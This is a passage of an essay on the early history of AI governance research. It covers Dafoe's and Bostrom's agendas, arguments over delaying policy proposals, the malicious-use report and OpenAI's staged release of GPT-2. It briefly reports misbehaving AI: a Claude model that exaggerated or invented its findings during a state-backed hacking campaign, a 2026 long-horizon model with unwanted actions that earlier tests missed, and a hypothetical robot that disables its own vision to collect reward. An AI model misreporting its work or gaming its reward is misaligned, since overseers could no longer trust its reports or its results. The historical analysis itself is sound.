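Several of these aims conflict. A government that can change its constitution quickly can also use that power to abolish elections. Stabilising the world might require intensive global surveillance, which could provide the tools for the totalitarianism that Dafoe feared in his own agenda. Bostrom and colleagues did not say how to weigh the aims against each other, and doing so would bring back the political disagreements they had set aside. They said their list was incomplete, but *Notes on policy desiderata for superintelligent AI*, written by a reader, is unsure how much of the full list they thought they had found, or why it was worth writing down so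 early. The list is probably most useful for checking what a proposal has overlooked.

### Jeffrey Ding's study of China

Most of this work was theoretical, but it also required finding out what the likely competitors were doing. Dafoe thought China was poorly understood and might be pivotal. He asked how much China would gain from being able to collect and share its citizens' data and keep foreign companies out, and whether it could lead the world in AI without making its science more open.

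*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) was the field's main early attempt to answer such questions with evidence. Ding compared China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology to identify what was new. He linked the strategy to what AI development depends on, such as hardware, data and talented scientists, and built an index to measure any country's AI potential. He also considered what China's plans might mean for AI safety, national security, the economy and how the state governs society.

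An index like this is useful because people who believe they are in a race need to know how far behind the other side is, and can do harm if they guess wrong. But the index measures a country's resources, and a country with fewer might still make the decisive discovery.

Ding later came to think that people were paying too much attention to discoveries. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argued that for a technology with so many uses, wide adoption by a country's businesses matters more. He found that China was weak at adoption, partly because it had been slow to take up earlier information technologies. If he is right, the race model is a poor guide to economic power, since the country that invents something first may gain less than the country that uses it best. The race model could still apply to a military technology that gives its first owner an overwhelming advantage.

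### Which questions became practical?

Researchers still organise the field in much the same way. *Advanced AI governance*, a 2023 literature review, begins with the technical landscape, including what forms AI might take and how and when it might develop.

Governments and research organizations now work on several of Dafoe's questions. In 2018 he asked how to measure AI progress and whether AI might speed up its own development. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic bears on both questions. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, which is part of what Dafoe wanted an international safety agency to do. He also asked how a government might restrict access to AI "assets (like compute)", and in October 2022 the United States began to limit exports of advanced AI chips to China.

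Companies have also had to answer Bostrom's question about openness. OpenAI withheld most technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. That July, Meta let the public download its Llama 2 model. A company cannot take back copies that people have downloaded, so Bostrom's plan to start open and close later works only for models it has not yet released.

Other questions remain theoretical. No government has had to decide whether a million copies of a program should have a million votes, and no international body has a monopoly on building advanced AI. No one knows which row of Dafoe's table on the cost of safety is correct, though companies and regulators already have to decide how much safety work is enough.

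## Why did early researchers hold back from concrete policy proposals?

In 2017 most people who worked on the safety of advanced AI thought it was too soon to ask governments for much. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Freitas-Groff (2017) wrote that the usual view was that only research was useful for now, and that even outreach to elites should wait. When he asked why, people told him that nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was little to ask for; that regulation might restrict careful developers and leave the field to careless ones; and that working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900. He was only partly convinced, and thought governments could already help the main developers coordinate.

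A month later, Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute made the fullest argument for waiting. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), he told effective altruists who wanted to work in the field that they were badly needed, but that most of them could not contribute directly yet.

### Flynn's argument

Flynn began with the questions a government would need to answer before it could choose well. These were largely the ones on Dafoe's agenda, such as whether AI would improve steadily or in a jump. The answers depend on one another, and nobody had defined the questions well enough to hand them to an economist or a lawyer. Until someone defined them, Flynn could not say whether developers should be strictly liable for AI accidents, or whether a country should want a national AI laboratory.

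Ordinary political instincts also seemed unreliable in AI policy. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue that openness, competition law and campaigns against autonomous weapons might do harm, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might do good. Nobody held these views firmly, and Flynn found them all counter-intuitive.

He also thought early mistakes would be hard to undo. Starting an arms race is much easier than stopping one, and people who have just lobbied for a law will struggle to get its opposite passed. He was confident of only three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, that governments run joint research projects in fairly neutral countries and let any country join.

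Flynn thought almost everything else should wait for the research. In the meantime, he thought people should build their skills and seek positions of influence, especially in the American federal government, even if their chances of getting one were low. The wait might end abruptly, with a short period in which the field needed a great many capable people at once.

Jade Leung, who read a draft, noticed that Flynn had a category for strategy research and another for carrying out policies, but none for the intermediate work of comparing laws or agreements that might put a strategy into effect. His argument gives good reasons not to lobby for a law whose effects nobody understands, but weaker reasons not to draft one.

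### Disentanglement research and the national laboratory

"Disentanglement research" was Flynn's term for turning vague, interlocking questions into ones that ordinary research can answer. He considered it a rare aptitude, like a gift for languages. He could recognise it in Bostrom's work but had tried and failed to do it himself. His best advice to beginners was to read widely, find a topic and "do magic".

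Ben Garfinkel suggested a more practical approach. Researchers could list ways AI might develop, then say that a given policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Flynn did not answer a question about a national AI laboratory, but Garfinkel's method offers a way to begin answering it. A "national laboratory" could build the most capable AI or test what companies build, and the effects of each depend on how fast AI improves.

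| | AI improves gradually | AI improves in a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory builds the most capable AI | Rivals have time to set up laboratories of their own, so a race becomes more likely | The government may control the decisive system, or a frightened rival may attack first |
| The laboratory tests AI that companies build | Its tests can improve along with the systems | It has little time to act, but officials at least know what the systems can do |

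Specialists can work on parts of the question. A historian could study how quickly rivals responded to earlier state projects, and a security expert could estimate how long a laboratory would keep its methods secret. A testing laboratory looks sensible whether AI improves quickly or slowly, so a government could set one up without knowing which will happen, as Britain later did with its AI Security Institute. Jack Clark also argued for modest policies that make sense in either case. Whether to build the most capable AI is still a hard question, because the answer depends on how fast AI improves.

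Even policies that sound safe can carry risks. Miles Brundage told Flynn that joint international projects might leak information and make AI more political. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections, though he thought that had drawbacks too.

### What Flynn's readers objected to

Many commenters liked the post, but several doubted that the picture would ever become clear enough to act on. One doubter with an inside view of policymaking pointed out that other people were not waiting. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and officials in Washington had noticed Vladimir Putin's recent remarks on AI, though they had paid little attention to AlphaGo. If researchers stayed silent, people who had thought less about the subject would write the policies and gain the influence that comes from being early. Researchers who spoke up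 first might get officials to think of AI as a safety problem before they thought of it as a military advantage.

This reader agreed with Flynn that early steps are hard to reverse, but used that point to argue against him. The reader reasoned that if the first laws shape all the later ones, it matters a great deal who writes them.

Another reader objected to the method, arguing that if ten clever effective altruists tried to list every hypothesis about how the medical establishment works, they would produce nonsense that someone with years of experience could refute in minutes. AI policy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated, so the reader thought people should learn how these work from the inside, if necessary by starting on less important issues. This objection is strong for questions like how a ministry will apply a rule, but weaker for how fast AI will improve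 or what a superhuman system would do, since no official has experience of that.

A third reader thought the window for some policies might last only one to five years, and would have preferred to try things, see what happened and adjust. Flynn would presumably have replied that nobody can adjust an arms race. But legislatures do amend most of the kinds of policy he listed as unclear, such as liability rules.

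The whole post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", including the career advice, which has aged better than the rest.

### Dafoe's case for experts over plans

By September 2020 Dafoe had given up on expecting research to produce the right policy in advance. He described research as a way to create assets for the people who would eventually make the important decisions. In what he called the product model, the main asset is the answer to a specific question, as when a funder pays for research on a COVID-19 vaccine. In the field-building model, which he preferred, most of the value lies in what people in the field learn, whom they know, and whether anyone powerful trusts them. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the research itself.

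His main example was the international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", although the planners would still learn a good deal from trying. He compared it to the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known, such as Soviet espionage and the institutional details of the United Nations. It also depended on individuals. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost scuttled the most serious plan for international control, and Bernard Baruch, who presented it, distorted it and argued for it badly.

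Flynn had expected the research to make policy work possible, while Dafoe expected the uncertainty to last until the crisis, when people with the right knowledge and connections would have to work out a plan quickly. Dafoe's view is more realistic, but the nuclear example only partly supports it, because the 1946 plan failed even though brilliant experts had access to the people in charge.

The 80% is also a guess by someone whose job was to build the field, and it would be hard to prove wrong. Dafoe qualified it himself, since he thought the product matters more as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and needs a written solution. He also advised most researchers to concentrate on producing good research, because that is how they become experts. In 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers, who published two major reports and 15 academic papers with their collaborators. This work included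 a quite concrete proposal, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extremely large profits.

### Muehlhauser and the problem of sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy had money to spend on AI policy but had trouble finding policies to support. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser explained that he often could not tell whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". Stricter regulation in America and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make the world richer and more cooperative, or it might leave less time for safety work.

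He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If half of that 60% is actually a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, or $100,000 per unit. The grant still has positive expected value, but a funder with better options will turn it down.

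Muehlhauser had no concrete list of policy goals to support, apart from things like better methods for checking that advanced AI is safe. Most of the money went to research, training, careers advice and institutions that could advise governments. Coefficient Giving likewise recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious ways to help when it entered the field.

Dafoe's model of success came from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 two American foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, one of its experts, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft the law they introduced that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads. The example fits his theory well, since the experts were ready and wrote their plan once the crisis had begun, but they also had a concrete proposal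 by the time the senators wanted one.

Three years after Flynn's post, a reader asked beneath it whether the disentangling had made any progress. In 2021, Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people, and that they agreed on very little, perhaps less than a few years before. They disagreed even on whether faster AI progress made an existential catastrophe more or less likely. One reader replied that it was fairly easy to find useful goals, such as making sure key decision-makers were well prepared. Muehlhauser answered that there was no consensus on goals of that kind either, though some of the doubters thought these goals would matter too little rather than do harm.

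### What waiting avoided and what it cost

AI governance researchers were still working out what they wanted when officials and the public began to take an interest. In the autumn of 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 knowledgeable people about 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, just after the survey closed.

The following April, Muehlhauser (2023) finally published a list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, which included licences for developing the most capable models, tracking of advanced chips, independent safety tests, and a way to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency. He wrote that many people had been asking him for such ideas. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately.

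The same post contains the best evidence that caution was worthwhile. A year earlier, Muehlhauser had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, though he thought more analysis could change his mind again. If Open Philanthropy had campaigned for the subsidies in 2022, it would have promoted a policy that Muehlhauser, the head of its AI governance programme, soon came to oppose. He was also doubtful about a national research cloud, a publicly funded supply of computing power, because it would let more people train dangerous models.

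*Position* (2024) warns that compulsory registration, disclosure or approval before sale could burden researchers and protect large companies from competition without making AI reliable. Several of Muehlhauser's ideas were rules of this sort, so rushing them risked designing them badly.

The harm from waiting is harder to measure, because nobody knows whether a finished proposal would have passed. In 2026 the White House intervened in Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific legal power to block a release and no fixed threshold for doing so. A law drafted earlier might have given them both. But analysts had been warning for years that AI models would matter for national security, so a lack of ideas cannot be the only reason officials had neither.

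In mid-2026, the head of the French think tank CeSIA came to the opposite conclusion from Flynn. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that governments and companies are ignoring good policies that already exist, while the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. CeSIA does advocacy, as its head openly says, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The early advice to do the research first may have contributed to the imbalance, but research is also safer to fund and more prestigious.

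The post also responds to former White House adviser Dean Ball, whose view that hasty laws will lock in the wrong approach is a modern version of Flynn's worry. Its reply is that if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, doing nothing is much riskier than passing hasty laws. This reply is limited, because a high chance of disaster increases both the value of a good law and the damage from a harmful one, without helping anyone tell them apart. Even now Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, finds near-term AI policy confusing apart from two recommendations.

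Flynn's advice to get into positions of influence has worked out better than his plan to wait for clarity. In 2025 alone, alumni of GovAI's programmes went on to the US Senate, Britain's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Brundage now complains of lost time, by which he mainly means 2025, when people like these already held such positions.

The avoidable failure was probably not doing the work that Leung had found missing from Flynn's scheme. Flynn and Muehlhauser had good reason not to campaign for policies that might backfire, but a few lawyers could have drafted a licensing law in 2019 without committing anyone to it, and revised it as AI changed. Muehlhauser's twelve ideas still needed that work in April 2023, when people were already asking him for policy ideas.

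## What happened when the early ideas about misuse were tried in practice?

The early researchers were reluctant to propose laws but willing to warn about misuse. Brundage, Avin and colleagues described in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm within about five years. They also suggested that AI researchers might sometimes need to publish less. A year later, three of them helped OpenAI act on that suggestion when it decided not to release its language model GPT-2.

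### The 2018 report

The report grew out of the workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Oxford and Cambridge researchers had held in February 2017. Brundage chaired it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On the first day, specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and robotics discussed threats and defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and achievable. Twenty-six people wrote the report, including Clark, Dafoe, Flynn, Garfinkel, Toner and Amodei, as well as people from a security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

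They considered only deliberate harm, and only AI that existed already or might plausibly exist within five years. This left out mass unemployment and races between developers. They listed 19 kinds of attack or abuse in three groups:

- Digital threats include automated hacking and messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.
- Physical threats include attacks with drones and other robots, and hackers making driverless cars crash.
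- Political threats include mass surveillance of dissidents, faked videos of politicians and propaganda written for individual voters.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change attacks in three ways. It would make familiar attacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. It would make new attacks possible, such as imitating a particular person's voice or exploiting flaws in AI systems. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace.

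The main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. It works better than mass-produced spam but takes skilled labour. As an invented example, suppose each message costs $20 in labour and one in a hundred succeeds. Each success costs the criminal $2,000, so only fairly rich people are worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost of a message to 10 cents, each success costs $10, and almost anybody is worth attacking.

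The report made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
- The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience, such as computer security, where companies hire teams to attack their own systems.
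- More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses and the general public.

Almost nobody could object to these early ideas, partly because they require little of anyone in particular. Brundage and colleagues said they mainly wanted to draw attention to the subject and that specific proposals might not be viable yet. Their caution was typical of the field at the time.

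*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was more adventurous about openness, a question Bostrom had already raised about advanced AI. It discussed whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, share some only with trusted organisations, or let customers use an AI system over the internet without giving them a copy. It also warned that companies might use fears of misuse as an excuse to keep commercial secrets. OpenAI later tried all three arrangements, and critics almost immediately accused it of having other motives.

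### How the scenarios compare with 2025 and 2026

In one of the report's short stories, a criminal group in eastern Europe gets hold of AI tools that find flaws in software. Large companies have been using the same tools to protect themselves for a year or two. The group's program infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people each pay €300 to recover their data.

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, although the model sometimes exaggerated or invented its findings. AI-assisted attacks became much more common in 2026, but most were familiar attacks carried out faster and more cheaply. AI also found software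 flaws faster than people could fix them. These developments are close to what the 2018 report called the expansion of existing threats, although no single epidemic has matched the one in the story.

Anthropic's case also complicates the prediction that attacks would be harder to trace. The company could watch the hackers because the model they used ran on its computers. Hackers who download an open model leave its developer no record of what they do with it, so their attacks may still be harder to trace.

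The report's warnings about fraud have held up well. Brundage and colleagues thought that chatbots might win people's trust in long conversations and "perhaps eventually" pass for another person on a video call. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were using AI-generated voice messages to impersonate senior American officials. Criminals had long impersonated people in authority, and AI now let them imitate those people's faces and voices.

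The evidence on influence operations is more mixed. AI has made propaganda cheaper to write, as Brundage and colleagues expected. In June 2025, OpenAI described several covert campaigns that had used its models to produce posts and comments, but most of the campaigns attracted few real readers. Getting people to see and believe propaganda is apparently harder than writing it. However, OpenAI could count only the campaigns it had caught, and it may have missed successful ones.

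The most dramatic scenario from Brundage and colleagues has come true the least. In it, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins the other robots in a Berlin ministry, sweeps floors for a while, then recognises the finance minister and explodes. Armies have since used drones that can steer themselves for part of an attack, notably in Ukraine, but no publicly known assassination resembles the one in the scenario. Brundage and colleagues had noted that much of robotics was improving slowly, which suggested that this scenario would take longer than those that need only software.

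The scenarios described the kinds of attack well but placed them somewhat too early. The five-year period they covered ended in February 2023, and the clearest cases of fraud and hacking came one to three years later. Nobody can score the scenarios as Levermore scored the survey forecasts, because the report gave no probabilities and said that some scenarios might never happen. Any list of 19 threats is likely to include a few that come true. The report's reasoning about costs deserves more credit than its list, because it explains why hacking and fraud grew as they did.

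### The Charter and the decision to withhold GPT-2

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It planned to share more of its research on safety, policy and standards instead. This resembles Bostrom's plan to start open and close later, and OpenAI told outsiders about the change before making it.

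In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model's terms, the promise was an attempt to reduce enmity. But it was easy to escape, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's values were good enough.

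OpenAI's first test of publishing less came ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue almost any passage for a page or more. On popular subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half its attempts were reasonable. It also repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

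OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the full model, the data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam in bulk. It described the decision as an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. Seven people wrote the announcement, including Amodei, Brundage and Clark, who had all worked on the malicious-use report. Dafoe and Ding had commented on drafts of the announcement.

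OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It also asked governments to track AI's effects on society and measure its capabilities.

### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. Researchers usually measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training.

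| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Some other researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model about this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.56 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

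OpenAI also gave the larger versions to selected partners before it released them to everyone. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's news articles. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result measures what a person and the model could do together.

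The Cornell researchers later gave each version a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since it would add little to what people already had. That reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but a company that always compares a model with the last one it released could reach a very dangerous model through a series of increases, each too small to make it stop.

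Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. They did not show that any extremist wanted to do so.

Detecting the model's writing was harder than producing it. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that this was not good enough to use alone. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so most of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

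By the end of August, Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, had made an open replica of GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as large. By November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models were already public. It had kept to its schedule partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

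The lack of known misuse is weak evidence for or against delaying GPT-2's release. The delay may have discouraged people who would have misused the model, or the model may have been too unreliable to interest them. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know about every threat. Its experiment had no comparison group, because nobody released an equally capable model without restrictions at the start.

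### Publicity stunt or precaution?

Many AI researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected it wanted attention. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that OpenAI gave some news outlets a demonstration while withholding the model from nearly everyone else. Researchers who doubted the claims reported in the press therefore could not check them.

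Clark more or less agreed that the press campaign was deliberate. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day of the announcement, he compared OpenAI to a manufacturer that, unlike most companies, starts by telling reporters that its new lawn mower sometimes leaks oil. He hoped that journalists, who thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, would report on them better if a company raised the subject itself. Brundage said in the same interview that other laboratories had withheld results before, but that giving misuse as the reason, and doing so openly, was new.

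Clark's explanation rebuts the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of seeking publicity. OpenAI wanted to publicize the problem, and doing so inevitably publicized the model too. Its post on GPT-2 also ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

Withholding GPT-2 also drew practical objections. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Cohen's argument that this held back research on countermeasures more than it held back copying, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. This is a good argument against withholding the model from everyone, but OpenAI's partners did have early access, so its force here depends on whether there were enough of them.

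Others defended the decision or took a middle position. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, argued that fake text had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. It also argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release but did not claim to know the right answer. It agreed with the malicious-use report that such decisions needed people from several fields.

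Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release did little good because others could easily copy the work, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, the sceptic about superintelligence, approved of a gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare". His own institute had taken a similar approach with its language model, Grover. Peter Eckersley, the most enthusiastic outside commentator, called the staged release a useful experiment, but he had co-written the malicious-use report and worked for the Partnership on AI, whose members included OpenAI.

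For a few months, some other developers voluntarily followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face chose not to release the largest GPT-2 model in a conversational demonstration, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, matching the size of models that were already public.

### Clark's second thoughts

Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that OpenAI had broadly foreseen what would happen but had got the timing wrong. He thought that people who understand a technology can often foresee its uses but have a poor record of predicting the date, scale and severity of the harm. He compared them to investors who are right about a company but run out of money before the share price reflects it.

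Language models did become useful to fraudsters and propagandists, but these were mostly later models, more capable than GPT-2. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

This led Clark to prefer arguing for a few ideas that would be good in any future, rather than many that would be good only if one forecast came true. He thought bad timing was especially dangerous in law because governments rarely give back powers. He called policy "a ratchet", and cited the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he believed had discouraged the building of reactors. He was therefore increasingly uneasy about restrictions on large open models, a worldwide pause, and licences for AI developers, which Muehlhauser had put on his list of ideas a year earlier.

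Clark also warned that strict proposals create opponents. People who are sure that AI may kill everyone can come to think that any measure is justified, and fail to notice how unreasonable their proposals sound to everybody else. He still supported one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor AI's effects and measure its abilities. Better measurements would help people make the kind of forecast he thought they got wrong.

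Clark's argument against broad powers is weaker than his argument for measurement. Governments sometimes give powers up. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report on their largest models. The spread of a technology can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Clark also worked for a company that a licensing law would have regulated. This does not make him wrong, and he had once favoured more regulation of large models, but it is a reason to check whether people with less at stake reach the same conclusion.

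### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new explanation of why the company had withheld GPT-2. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it had practiced for that moment by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected gradual progress and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it, an approach it called "iterative deployment".

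Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before, accused it of rewriting history. According to Nolan, Brundage said that no part of the GPT-2 decision had depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he thought was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. Security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

The records from 2019 mostly support him. The announcement gave spam, impersonation and fake news as reasons for the decision, and did not mention a jump to general intelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same day, Brundage said that evidence was growing for "a more sort of gradual world". But OpenAI was right that the decision was partly meant as practice. In August 2019, Clark told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building artificial general intelligence would need many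 past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Brundage's account also simplifies events slightly, because OpenAI adopted staged release only in May, three months after withholding the model.

Brundage worried that OpenAI was making safety concerns look alarmist, so that anyone who wanted to delay the release of a later model would need overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if AI is improving exponentially, a company that waits to see harm before it acts will act too late. On this view, a precaution that looks silly afterwards may still have been reasonable.

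### What became of staged release

Developers rarely release one model in larger and larger versions over many months, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They more often control who can use a model and how. OpenAI made this change with its next large model, GPT-3. From June 2020 it let selected developers and researchers use its models through an online interface, without giving them copies. This was the third arrangement that the malicious-use report had suggested. Unlike publishing a model in steps, it lets the company see how people use the system and cut off those who abuse it.

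Running the service also showed OpenAI that the early warnings were incomplete. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Research on an unreleased model could not easily have revealed this, which is the best argument for iterative deployment.

A developer can control access to a model only while nobody else has a copy. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online and planned to release the model itself later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Somebody leaked the model after 12 days, but a study of possible social harms usually takes weeks or months.

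Developers also choose who gets early access, so testers who find embarrassing problems may fear losing it. To prevent this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to pick the testers. Government institutes and outside evaluators now examine some models before release, but the developer usually still decides what they see and whether to act on their findings.

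A case from July 2026 shows how far the practice has changed. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), the company reported that the model failed in ways earlier tests had not caught, and that OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from those failures, trained the model further, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

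In 2019 OpenAI worried about what people would do with GPT-2, while in 2026 the problem was unwanted actions by the model itself. The first stage in 2026 also took place inside the company, before any public release, and it changed OpenAI's plans, whereas each stage of the GPT-2 release had led to the next. The 2026 case is the strongest evidence that releasing AI in stages can do some good, though it comes from the company whose model had failed.

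Critics of iterative deployment would still have reasons for concern. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual releases can expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fixed it. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, said the approach works best when each system differs only slightly from the last. A model that can work alone for much longer than earlier ones is a larger change, and OpenAI's existing tests had missed its failures.

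## How did this work relate to work on the harms of existing AI?

In 2016 and 2017, most people in AI policy worked on driverless cars, drones, jobs, privacy and biased software. Only a small share worked on much more capable AI, and official reports of the time gave it a few pages at most. Critics later argued that even this small field did harm, because it drew money and attention away from people AI was already hurting.

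### The White House report

Between May and July 2016 the White House held five public workshops on AI, which more than 2,000 people attended. It also asked for written comments and received 161. The commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI would be unwise for now, and that agencies could adapt their existing rules, such as those on car safety.

In October the National Science and Technology Council made 23 recommendations. Three concerned driverless vehicles, drones and air traffic. Two concerned fairness. Federal agencies should have evidence that any AI they use in important decisions about individuals works and treats people fairly, and they should check that state and local governments have such evidence for AI they buy with federal grants. In three more, the council asked officials to track progress in AI at home and abroad, and companies to warn the government when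 a milestone was close. Others dealt with basic research, technical staff for regulators, a single policy on autonomous weapons, and a follow-up study of jobs, which the White House published in December as *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

Officials borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to explain how software can discriminate without anyone intending it. A program is trained to tell real names from false ones. Because people who make up a name often pick something fanciful, it learns to treat a first name nobody else has as probably false. To use invented numbers, suppose 9,900 users belong to an ethnic majority and 100 to a minority with its own names. A first name held by 1% of a group would belong to 99 people in the majority but one in the minority, and the program would flag that person as a fake purely because the group is small.

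The same chapter also covered safety. Officials quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three others, which describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so might disable its own vision. They thought fairness and safety were related as technical problems, a connection that few people on either side of the later dispute stated as plainly. In both cases, developers are trying to prevent unintended behaviour and to gather evidence that it is unlikely.

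Officials held that distant worries about general AI should hardly affect current policy, but they wanted the government to fund research on longer-term capabilities and watch for signs of them. Researchers at the workshops suggested three such signs: a robot as good as a person at all routine housework, a single method that could do jobs that had needed several, and a system that could apply what it learned from translating English into Spanish to something like writing poetry in Russian. Language models have since achieved the last two.

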